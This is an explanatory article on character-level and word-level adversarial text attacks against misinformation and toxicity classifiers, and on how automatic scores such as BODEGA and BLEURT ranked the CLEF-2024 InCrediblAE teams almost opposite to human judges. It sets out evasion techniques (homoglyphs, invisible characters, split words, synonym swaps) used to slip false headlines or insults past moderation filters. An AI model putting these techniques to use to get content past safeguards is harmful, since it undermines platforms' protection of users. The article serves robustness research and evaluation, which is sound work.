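# Automatic scores and human judgement of adversarial text altered at character level

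## What is adversarial text, and what is a character-level change?

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered slightly so that an automatic classifier changes its decision, while a person should still understand it the same way. Researchers mostly grade such alterations with automatic scores, which can differ sharply from human judgement. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task, a research competition in which all teams work on the same data, where one attack came last on the automatic ranking and first with human judges.

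Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. The victim classifier is the model whose decision the attacker wants to change. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a case from content moderation, where platforms filter what their users post. Someone wants to cause panic with the false headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!", but the platform's classifier blocks it. The person then replaces "approaching" with "coming". If the classifier allows this version, the attack has worked, because the new headline gives readers the same false alarm.

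Let x be the original text, x* the altered text and f the victim classifier. The attacker wants f(x*) ≠ f(x) while keeping x* as similar to x as possible. Running the classifier on both texts shows whether the inequality holds. Similarity is harder to measure for text than for images, because a letter is either kept or replaced, whereas a program can shift pixels by amounts too small to see. Image researchers therefore cap the largest shift they allow in any one pixel.

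An example from the 2023 paper shows how hard the similarity requirement can be to apply. A sentence in a news article began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and called the Trump administration firm towards Russia. The victim classifier labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier switched to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning. A careful reader might object that the new wording presents the hysteria as a reason rather than an obstacle.

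### What the reader sees

That swap is a word-level change, which replaces, inserts or removes whole words. The resulting text is usually spelled correctly, and the risk is that its meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a film review in which a synonym-swapping program changed the meaning but left the words easy to read, turning "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

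Losses of this kind are common. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. Participants labelled 88.78% of the original reviews correctly, but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The loss depended a good deal on the attack. For two attacks, participants were right 55.4% of the time, which is little better than guessing, while for four others they were right about as often as with the originals.

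A character-level change alters single characters, usually without changing the choice of words. It makes the text look worse, though how much worse varies widely.

Typos are the most visible kind of character-level change. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, altered the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless" in ten ways. Slips to a neighbouring key gave "Adverssrial attaxks are harmless". Dropping the vowels gave "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss", and stray symbols turned the last word into "h}ar}m}less". They picked nearly all of these changes because they expected people to still be able to read the text. The exception was a full shuffle of the letters ("idaAasvrler tstkaac"), which they included only for completeness. People also make many such changes without a program, and *Perturbations in the Wild* draws on more than 600,000 character changes from text that people had written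 themselves.

Attackers can also split words with spaces, as in "A d v e r sar ial". This keeps every letter in order, but the reader has to put the word back together. In the 2024 shared task, judges marked a high proportion of one team's split-word texts as making no sense.

A homoglyph is a character that looks the same or nearly the same as another but has a different code. Many are only near matches, such as the digit 1 for the letter l or a Greek epsilon for the "e" in "ergo", and a reader who looks closely will spot the substitution. The quality of the match varies even among replacements for a single character. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of altered exam questions, shows several replacements for the digit 7. One is easy to read as a 7, while another looks quite different.

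Other homoglyphs, such as the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а, have the same shape in most fonts, so readers cannot tell them apart by looking. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level changes out of their survey on the grounds that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. This is a fair description of typos, but people cannot easily detect a Cyrillic а in an English word.

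Finally, there are invisible characters, which have a code but print nothing and take up no room. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) put 1,000 of them into the title of their paper, *Bad Characters*. They group these with two other tricks that use control characters. One changes the order in which text appears on the screen, and the other deletes neighbouring characters from the display.

### Codes, shapes and tokens

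Two texts can look the same and still differ in how they are stored. A computer stores text as a series of numbers, one or more for each character. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software uses, assigns these numbers, known as code points. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that sets out the standard's design, explains that Unicode defines only the codes and leaves the printed shapes, or glyphs, to the makers of fonts. The chapter also treats letters of different scripts as distinct characters even when they look alike. Latin a therefore has the code point U+0061 and Cyrillic а has U+0430, although a font designer can draw them identically.

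For a program that compares codes, these two letters are as different as a and q. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) notes that programs can easily tell any two character sequences apart, while people may find it very hard. Stripping out every invisible character would remove some that affect meaning. In Persian, one series of letters means "names of", but with an invisible non-joiner between two of the letters, it means "a letter". The non-joiner prints nothing but changes how its neighbours connect.

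A language model usually receives text as numbered units, called tokens, rather than as shapes or raw codes. A tokeniser cuts the text into these units and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Early systems cut text into words and punctuation marks, and replaced any that were not in their dictionary with a general marker for "unknown". Many later systems also split words into common fragments, so an unfamiliar word can still reach the model as a string of familiar pieces.

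Boucher and colleagues explain how this process is affected by character changes that leave a word looking the same to a reader. When a Cyrillic а replaces a Latin one in an English word, the resulting unit may be in the tokeniser's list, but it is rare and the model has probably learned little about it. If the unit is not in the list, the model receives the marker for "unknown". An invisible character inside a word can make the tokeniser split the word into several shorter ones.

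Character-level changes can drastically alter a model's output. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues found that Google Translate rendered "paypal" correctly in Russian, but translated it as "father" when the word contained one Cyrillic а. They also gave a model the sentences "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud", which it classified as contradictory with 99.8% confidence. Adding a handful of invisible characters lowered that confidence to 0.3%. A toxicity classifier's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after a change that did not affect how the insult looked on screen.

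These figures are from 2021, and models have improved since. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* reports that most popular language models now detect homoglyphs and substitute the ordinary characters, although they still fail on some. Some models don't use a list of words or fragments. One is ByT5, which Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) used in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. It processes text as bytes, the small units in which computers store codes. It can therefore represent any character, but Latin a and Cyrillic а are still different bytes. Tokenisation also affects measurement, because the models that estimate whether two texts mean the same depend on it.

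Boucher and colleagues define an imperceptible change as a modification to a text's encoding that either makes no visible difference when standards-compliant software displays the text, or makes a difference too subtle for the average reader to notice in common fonts.

A program can check the "no difference" half of this definition by drawing both texts and comparing the images. Checking the "too subtle" half requires asking readers or using a substitute. Boucher and colleagues accept either a computer vision model that cannot tell the images apart or a limit on how far the pixels may differ. Both halves also depend on the font. A designer may draw the Cyrillic letter a slightly differently from the Latin one, or make a normally invisible character display its code number. If a font has no shape for a character, most systems show a placeholder symbol, which is easy to notice. Boucher and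 colleagues judged visibility in their own work using a single font, GNU Unifont.

A year earlier, Morris and colleagues had written that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. This was true enough for the words and misspellings they were studying, but text altered with identical homoglyphs or invisible characters looks the same as the original on the page, even though its character codes differ.

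### What "quality" can mean

An attack that changes the classifier's decision may still be a poor one, and people may judge its quality by at least four criteria.

Researchers may mean that the altered text says the same as the original, which is called meaning preservation. They test this in different ways. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people directly, on a four-point scale, whether the meaning had survived. They also used a looser test, which they call validity, of whether people still put the text in the same class, such as "negative review". The two tests can give different results. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class.

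They may mean that the text is legible. Seth and colleagues define legibility by whether a literate person can decipher the altered words. Their data suggest that legibility depends on more than how many letters have changed. A simple statistical model using only the number of replaced letters and the distance of the altered word from the original matched the researchers' own judgements of legibility 56.7% of the time.

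Or they may mean that readers do not notice the change. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this as the share of altered words that participants could pick out. They separately measured suspicion, the belief that a program has tampered with the text, by asking whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Suspicion matters in practice because people may refuse to engage with a message whose letters have odd shapes, even if they can read every word, as Przybyła and colleagues point out in their overview of the shared task.

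Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an adversarial example may have to meet, besides fooling the model. They illustrate each with a line of Shakespeare altered to break it.

| Constraint | What it requires of the altered text | "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" with the constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | It means the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
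| Grammaticality | It respects the rules of grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | It stays close to the original, character by character | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | It appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Not every attack has to meet all four. Someone who alters a paper to get it past a plagiarism checker needs to keep the grammar correct. Raising suspicion doesn't matter to someone who distributes illegal copies of a document, because the people who download it know it has been altered and do not mind.

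The list only partly matches the four senses of quality. Semantics and non-suspicion each correspond directly to one of the senses. Grammaticality and overlap describe the text itself, and a program can check them without a reader. Legibility has no constraint of its own. Semantics covers it indirectly, because Morris and colleagues hold that a misspelled text keeps its meaning as long as readers can correct the misspellings. On that view, "idaAasvrler tstkaac" loses the meaning of "Adversarial attacks" because it is illegible, even though neither word was replaced with a different one.

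A text can also have one of the other properties without the rest. Anyone will notice the digits in "he110", and nearly anyone will read it as "hello". A reader will also notice the mistakes in "Adversarial attacs rae harmless", which Eger and Benz made with errors from Wikipedia's editing history, but may well blame hasty typing and suspect nothing. "Am I gonna compare thee" has no misspelling and means much the same as the original, but it looks wrong to anyone who knows the sonnet. The setting matters too, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework could look very odd in an academic paper.

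Conversely, changing a single digit can alter a text's meaning without making it look wrong. Przybyła and colleagues mention a change of year from 1990 to 1991. The new text is as legible and grammatical as the old one, and a reader who sees it alone has no reason to suspect anything. In a fact-checking task, where the classifier has to decide whether a claim is true, the change can make a true claim false.

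## How do automatic scores rate an attack?

Automatic evaluation combines a count of the decisions an attack changes with an estimate of how close each altered text is to the original. Researchers estimate closeness using edit distance, several kinds of language model and sometimes a grammar checker. These measures can rank the same attacks differently.

### Success rate

The success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the victim classifier changes its decision. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and image models, every paper it catalogues reports a success rate, but the definitions vary. For example, some researchers search a model's response for stock refusal phrases, while others have a second model judge the response.

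Researchers who attack classifiers also differ in which texts they include, so the same success rate can mean different things in two papers. Morris and colleagues start only from texts that the model had classified correctly. In one version of their test, Przybyła and colleagues count any change of decision as a success, even a change from the wrong label to the right one. In another version, they include only non-credible texts that the classifier had caught, since a malicious user would want to get those through. *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves out any text that a large language model refused to answer.

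The success rate also doesn't measure how much an attack changes the text. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attack programs on news articles. One of them, SCPN, which rewrites whole sentences, changed the classifier's decision on 82% of the articles, the second-highest rate of the eight. But on scales from 0 to 1, the rewritten articles scored only 0.09 for similarity of meaning to the originals and 0.02 for similarity of characters.

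### Edit distance

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and two edits away from "Haloo".

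A program can work out the distance d between texts a and b one character at a time. If both texts begin with the same character, the program removes it from each and carries on. If they begin differently, it tries each kind of edit and keeps the cheapest:

d(a, b) = 1 + min{ d(a′, b), d(a, b′), d(a′, b′) }

Here a′ and b′ are the texts without their first characters, and the three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. When one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

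This calculation ignores the shapes of characters and the meaning of words. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of "ca||", where vertical bars replace the two letters l. A reader may take this for "call", yet "ca||" and "cart" are both two edits away from "call".

Other researchers measure the perturbation rate, which is the share of a text's tokens that the attack changed. *PivotAttack* reports it alongside the success rate. This measure is even cruder for character-level changes, because a word with one look-alike letter counts as much as a word replaced altogether.

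### Models that compare meaning

To estimate whether two texts mean the same, many researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. They treat the embeddings u and v of the two texts as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1.

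The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Google released in 2018. Morris and colleagues report that its scores correlate at 0.782 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, and that a version of the language model BERT trained for the purpose reaches 0.865. These are good results, but the pairs are ordinary sentences that nobody had altered to fool a model.

Because one embedding represents the whole text, a wrong detail may barely change it. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) includes a program's description of a video game that correctly gives the age rating as T for "teen", but then adds that the game "is rated t (for physical)". LaBSE, another sentence encoder, gave this description a similarity of 0.92 to the correct one.

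Embeddings and edit distance can also give opposite rankings of how much two attacks change a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared attack programs on a BERT model that sorts news by topic. DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, made an average of 11.75 edits per text, and its texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 under the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, made 53.18 edits and scored 0.84. The typos were therefore a much smaller change than the synonyms by edit distance, but a larger one by cosine similarity.

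BERTScore compares texts token by token instead. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the formulas, which for an original x and an altered text x* are:

- Precision P = the average, over the tokens of x*, of each token's highest cosine with any token of x
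- Recall R = the average, over the tokens of x, of each token's highest cosine with any token of x*
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Negation shows the weakness of this method most clearly. Suppose an attacker turns "The claim is true" into "The claim is not true". All four original words still have a match, so recall stays close to 1. Only "not" lacks a good match. If its best cosine is 0.7 and the other four are 1, precision is 4.7/5 = 0.94 and F1 is 0.97, although the sentence now means the opposite. In practice, the other cosines would also fall slightly because the context has changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) raises the same concern, because BERT does not seem to handle negation correctly, and adds that replacing an adjective with its antonym could also pass a check based on BERTScore.

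BERTScores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, reports scores above 0.98 for word-level attacks that modified around 7% to 14% of a paper's text. An attack that restyled whole sentences had a modification rate of over 130% and still scored 0.86. The study treats the scores above 0.98 as a sign that the changes preserved the original meaning, but they are weak evidence of that, since a long paper with a few reversed claims would probably score about as well.

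BLEURT is a language model trained to output a similarity rating directly. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* describes older measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, as often unreliable substitutes for human judgement. According to the documentation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, BLEURT's developers started from BERT and trained it further, first on artificially altered sentences and then on people's ratings of translations.

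This training helps catch some errors that a sentence encoder misses. BLEURT gave the faulty video-game description 0.61, where LaBSE had given it 0.92. But BLEURT can also be too strict. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* also includes a case where a program answered "Sure.", a perfectly good way to express agreement. This answer got 0.09 from BLEURT and 0.56 from LaBSE.

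### Grammar and fluency

Grammar checkers and perplexity scores measure whether the altered text reads like normal language. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. In half of TextFooler's examples, it found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives token tᵢ the probability p(tᵢ) after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text with N tokens is:

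PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled text has higher perplexity than fluent text. *LBA* (2026) reports perplexity under GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the increase in grammatical errors. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* notes that researchers have not agreed on a single measure of naturalness for text or on a perplexity above which a text should count as suspect.

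Perplexity is calculated from the altered text alone, so it cannot show that the meaning has changed. If "summer's" becomes "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", the line is still grammatical and might be nearly as predictable. Some researchers now ask a large language model to compare the altered text with the original. *LBA* uses GPT-4o to judge whether altered texts are consistent with the originals and fully understandable. *SPARTA* (2025) combines a language model's ratings with cosine similarity, because it is still unclear how reliable such ratings are.

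### Fixing a threshold

The usual way to combine similarity with success is to set a limit. Researchers choose a distance G and a maximum value ε, and count an attack as successful only if

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and G(x, x*) ≤ ε.

They then report the share of texts on which the attack met both conditions. For images, G is the size of the pixel shift, which *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls a good proxy for what people can perceive. For text, researchers commonly limit the cosine distance between sentence embeddings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use edit distance, and call a classifier k-robust on a text if no version within k edits changes its decision.

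An attack's success rate depends heavily on the similarity limits applied to it. TextFooler's developers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of a word and its replacement, while the developers of a rival program, GeneticAttack, required at least 0.75. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search method was more successful. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

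*SPARTA* points out that a limit that works for one encoder may not work for another. Limits may not transfer between tasks either. Przybyła and colleagues ask how many words an attacker could swap in a genuine news article before it stopped being credible, and they see no easy way to choose a number that would guarantee the original label still applied.

Their benchmark, BODEGA, therefore reverses the procedure. It tests attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, using about 400 texts for each of four tasks: partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. An attack must first change the classifier's decision, and the benchmark then measures how similar the altered text is to the original. The first condition has a natural cut-off, since the classifier either changes its label or does not, so similarity can remain a matter of degree.

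### The BODEGA score

For an original text x and its altered version x*, the score is:

BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from a version of BLEURT called BLEURT-20. BLEURT occasionally produces numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, and BODEGA moves these to the nearer end. The character score turns edit distance into a similarity:

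character score = 1 − d(x, x*) / max(|x|, |x*|)

The vertical bars stand for the length of a text in characters. Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 and 1, because the edit distance cannot exceed that length.

Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT because its scores correlate better with human judgement than BLEU or BERTScore scores do. They also valued its training on artificial examples of contradiction, which should help it detect when a small change, such as an added "not", reverses the meaning. They included the character score to credit alterations that rely on visual resemblance, such as "ca||". Edit distance does this only indirectly, by rewarding attacks that change few characters.

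The claim "NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope into orbit in 1990." has 60 characters. If one attacker replaces the Latin a in "launched" with a look-alike Cyrillic а, and another changes 1990 to 1991, each has made one edit and gets a character score of 1 − 1/60 = 0.983. But only the changed year makes the claim false. Only the semantic score can separate the two edits, and it may penalise the Cyrillic letter more than the wrong year because BLEURT receives tokens rather than the shapes of letters.

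Some changes of the second kind receive top scores. Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 fact-checking examples with the highest BODEGA scores from one pairing of attack and classifier. In five of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. The attack program had often altered names or numbers.

Invisible characters produce the opposite error. If someone adds 97 invisible non-joiners to the end of "123", the result still looks just like "123" on the screen. But it is 100 characters long and 97 edits away from the original, so the character score is 1 − 97/100 = 0.03. Adding 97 visible letters would give the same score. Even if BLEURT rated the original and altered strings as identical, the BODEGA score could not exceed 0.03.

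### Spaces and capital letters

Many attack programs split a text into tokens and lose its original capitals and spacing when they put it back together. Przybyła and colleagues state that BODEGA's scoring disregards these differences because the attacker did not intend them. They do not explain how it does so, which matters for attacks that split words on purpose. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that attackers do insert and delete spaces in practice.

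If the scoring program removes every space before it compares the texts, "A d v e r sar ial" becomes identical to "Adversarial" and gets a character score of 1. If the program only repairs the spacing that a tokeniser typically disturbs, such as a gap before a comma, the six added spaces still count, and the 17-character split word scores 1 − 6/17 = 0.65. If all spaces are removed, an attacker could split every word in a text without lowering the character score. The semantic score would then be the only check, and it would work only if BLEURT received the text with the added spaces.

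Ignoring capitals has a smaller effect, but it can still hide a change of meaning, because "WHO" and "who" would count as the same word. A rule about spaces would probably not help with the string of non-joiners, because Unicode does not class the non-joiner as a space.

### Averaging over sentences and texts

BLEURT compares single sentences, but many of the texts in BODEGA are longer, so the scoring program splits the original and altered texts into sentences and uses edit distance to match each sentence with its counterpart. It then applies BLEURT to every pair and takes the average as the semantic score. Propaganda texts are single sentences and need no splitting. In fact-checking, each text is a claim with evidence about it, and the program only separates the claim from the evidence.

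Averaging can hide a serious change in a long text. If one sentence in a 20-sentence article falls to 0.4 and the others stay at 1, the semantic score is still 0.97. This matters less for news articles, which tend to repeat their message. Przybyła and colleagues judged that the meaning had changed significantly in only one of the 20 highest-scoring news examples they inspected, compared with eight out of 20 for rumours, which are threads of social media posts. Later posts in a thread often drift from the subject instead of repeating it, so one or two altered words can change what the whole thread is about.

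Evidence has a similar effect on the character score in fact-checking. If 540 characters of evidence accompany the claim about the Hubble telescope, changing the year lowers the character score by only 1/600, to 0.998, compared with 0.983 without the evidence. The semantic score is less affected because the claim is still one of only two parts.

To rate an attack as a whole, BODEGA averages the scores of all the attacked texts and counts every failure as zero. If the attack succeeds on k of n texts, this works out as:

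average BODEGA score = (k/n) × (average of semantic × character score over the k successes)

The fraction k/n is the success rate. The score is this rate multiplied by the combined similarity, so an attack that doubles its success rate can halve its similarity and keep the same score. Suppose one method succeeds on 30% of texts with a combined similarity of 0.95, while another succeeds on every text with a similarity of 0.6. Their scores are 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. With a 30% success rate, the first method could not score above 0.3 even if its altered texts were indistinguishable from the originals.

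Przybyła and colleagues' results for partisan news contain a real case of this. The figures are averages over four victim classifiers.

| Attack program | What it changes | Success rate | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

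DeepWordBug kept its texts closest to the originals on both measures of similarity, yet its total is less than half that of BERT-ATTACK.

Unlike the total, the semantic and character scores in the table are averages over successful attacks only. In their overview of the 2024 shared task, Przybyła and colleagues describe these scores more loosely, as averages over the dataset. The table fits the narrower definition, because DeepWordBug could not have a character score of 1.00 with a success rate of 0.33 if failed attacks counted as zero.

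As a result, the similarity columns compare programs on different sets of texts. A program that succeeds only when the classifier is easy to fool may need very small changes, and its average similarity will be high partly for that reason. To make the comparison fair, *LBA* excludes from its quality ranking any method whose success rate is more than 20% below the others. BODEGA includes such methods, and the zeros lower their totals.

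Researchers still report all of these scores together, and the scores can rank methods differently. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) compares a new word-level attack, BeamAttack, with earlier ones. DeepWordBug consistently had the highest character scores, and BeamAttack usually had the highest success rate. OpenFact, which had come first in the automatic ranking of the 2024 shared task, had the best BODEGA scores against the classifier RoBERTa.

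## What did people say about attacks that a benchmark had already ranked?

In the 2024 shared task, InCrediblAE, the organisers ranked six attack methods by BODEGA score. People then judged whether the altered texts in a sample from each team had kept their meaning. The ranking based on human judgement was almost the reverse of the BODEGA ranking.

InCrediblAE was Task 6 of CheckThat! 2024, a group of competitions on detecting misinformation. The six teams had to alter texts from five domains, BODEGA's original four and a new one of tweets about false COVID-19 claims, to fool three victim classifiers in each domain. One classifier was a BiLSTM, a small neural network of an older type, and the other two were based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

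Przybyła and colleagues trained the RoBERTa classifier to resist attacks by running BERT-ATTACK, a word-swapping program, on the training texts and then training the classifier further on a mixture of the original texts and the successful attacks. The teams learned which model it was only a week before the submission deadline.

Each team altered 2,231 texts for each of the three classifiers. With the output of two older programs that the organisers ran for comparison, the total was 53,544 altered texts. The automatic ranking ordered teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 pairings of domain and classifier.

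### What the teams changed

Three teams changed words. One of them, OpenFact, combined several existing attack programs. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* that they tried one combination after another to raise the BODEGA score. For fact-checking, they settled on CLARE, a program that uses a language model to replace words, insert new ones or merge neighbouring ones.

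TextTrojaners replaced words with a language model's suggestions or removed them (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*). Palöri used a list of synonyms, and a language model for words not on the list. The team added the list because the language model alone sometimes suggested opposites. For example, it might suggest "hate" for "love" in "I love you" (He, Song and Massey, 2024, *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*).

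The other three teams changed characters. SINAI replaced letters with homoglyphs. Its program also deleted some one-character tokens, such as quotation marks (Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías and colleagues, 2024, *SINAI at CheckThat! 2024*). MMU_NLP tested both homoglyphs and word replacement, and competed with the homoglyph version (Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams, 2024, *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*). TurQUaz chose a mixture of homoglyphs and split words because it had the best average results of the methods they tried (Demirok, Mergen and colleagues, 2024, *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*).

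| Team | Main kind of change | Average BODEGA score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.746 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.707 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Split words and homoglyphs | 0.486 | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.478 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs | 0.385 | 96% |
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.351 | 99% |

Both homoglyph teams also scored below BERT-ATTACK, which the organisers had included as a reference and which averaged 0.426.

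### How people judged the texts

The human judgements cover only one of the 15 pairings of task and classifier, fact-checking with RoBERTa. Each text in this task consists of a claim and evidence from Wikipedia. Przybyła and colleagues chose fact-checking because even a small change to such a text can alter its meaning and therefore its correct label. They drew 100 successful attacks at random from each team's submission, which gave 600 pairs of original and altered texts.

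The annotators saw both versions of each text, with the differences highlighted, and labelled the altered text as preserving the meaning, changing it, or making no sense. In the guidelines' examples, replacing "fictional setting" with "fictional background" in a passage about Middle-earth preserved the meaning, while replacing "real" with "fictional" in "Carol Danvers is a real person" changed it. Word-level attacks could therefore have done well if they had found good synonyms.

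Six participants and six organisers labelled the pairs, with one label per pair from each group. The organisers asked participants to spend about an hour on 100 pairs, or about 36 seconds per pair. If the two labels differed, another organiser added a third to settle the disagreement. If all three differed, the label given with the most confidence counted.

The first two annotators agreed moderately well. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.52. If pₒ is the share of pairs on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

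κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If annotators would agree on half the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on about 76%. Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report a slightly higher kappa of 0.59, averaged over pairs of annotators.

Half of the annotators came from the competing teams, so they had an interest in the result. They also knew more about homoglyphs than most readers, which may have helped them ignore odd letters. Przybyła and colleagues do not say whether participants could judge their own team's texts. But an organiser also labelled every pair, and such bias is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 99% to 7%. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains the anonymised labels and the altered texts, so other researchers can check for it.

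### Two nearly opposite rankings

Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for identical rankings. If d is the difference between a team's two ranks and n is the number of teams, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

OpenFact came first on the leaderboard and fifth with the human judges, so its squared difference in rank is 16. The squared difference is also 16 for TextTrojaners, 9 for MMU_NLP, 25 for SINAI, and 0 for TurQUaz and Palöri, which each had the same rank in both. These add up to 66, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 66)/210 = −0.89. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in 30.

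The exact order of the human ranking is uncertain because, with 100 texts per team, chance could easily account for the gap between 99% and 96%, or between 14% and 7%. He and colleagues credit Palöri's synonym list for its better results with the judges than other word-level teams, but a lead of three to seven texts in a hundred is weak evidence for this. The large gaps are much more certain. People accepted nearly all of the homoglyph texts, well over half of TurQUaz's texts and very few of the texts with changed words.

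### Rare success and low similarity

The judges saw only one of the 15 pairings that the leaderboard covers, so a fairer comparison uses the automatic scores for that pairing alone. The semantic and character scores are again averages over successful attacks.

| Team | Success rate | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
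| OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Palöri | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

With the pairing matched, the BODEGA score's rank correlation with the judges' verdicts is −0.94, even further from agreement than the leaderboard's. But the semantic score, the only component meant to measure meaning, is almost unrelated to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.09. The strong negative correlation appears when the formula multiplies similarity by the success rate, because the two homoglyph teams succeeded least often.

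SINAI had the highest semantic and character scores of the six teams, but it came last on BODEGA score only because half of its attacks failed. Dividing each team's BODEGA score by its success rate gives the average similarity of its successful texts. By that measure, SINAI comes first with 0.88, ahead of TextTrojaners with 0.82. The human judges saw only successful attacks, so SINAI's failures could not affect their judgements.

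The same pattern holds over the whole competition. SINAI changed the classifier's decision on an average of 41% of texts, compared with 94% for OpenFact and 97% for TextTrojaners. But SINAI's semantic score averaged 0.88, the best of any team, and ranked first in 12 of the 15 pairings. SINAI's texts stayed close to the originals according to both BLEURT and the human judges.

SINAI's success rate was low partly because the team chose to save computing time. In news articles and rumours, which are long, Valle-Aguilera and colleagues never altered more than one token per text. Their attacks on rumours worked between 10% and 17% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other teams used far more queries. Against the RoBERTa classifier, TextTrojaners sent an average of 15,458 queries per rumour, while SINAI sent 149. BODEGA scores do not take queries into account, so the leaderboard rankings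 reflect how long the teams searched as well as what kinds of change they made.

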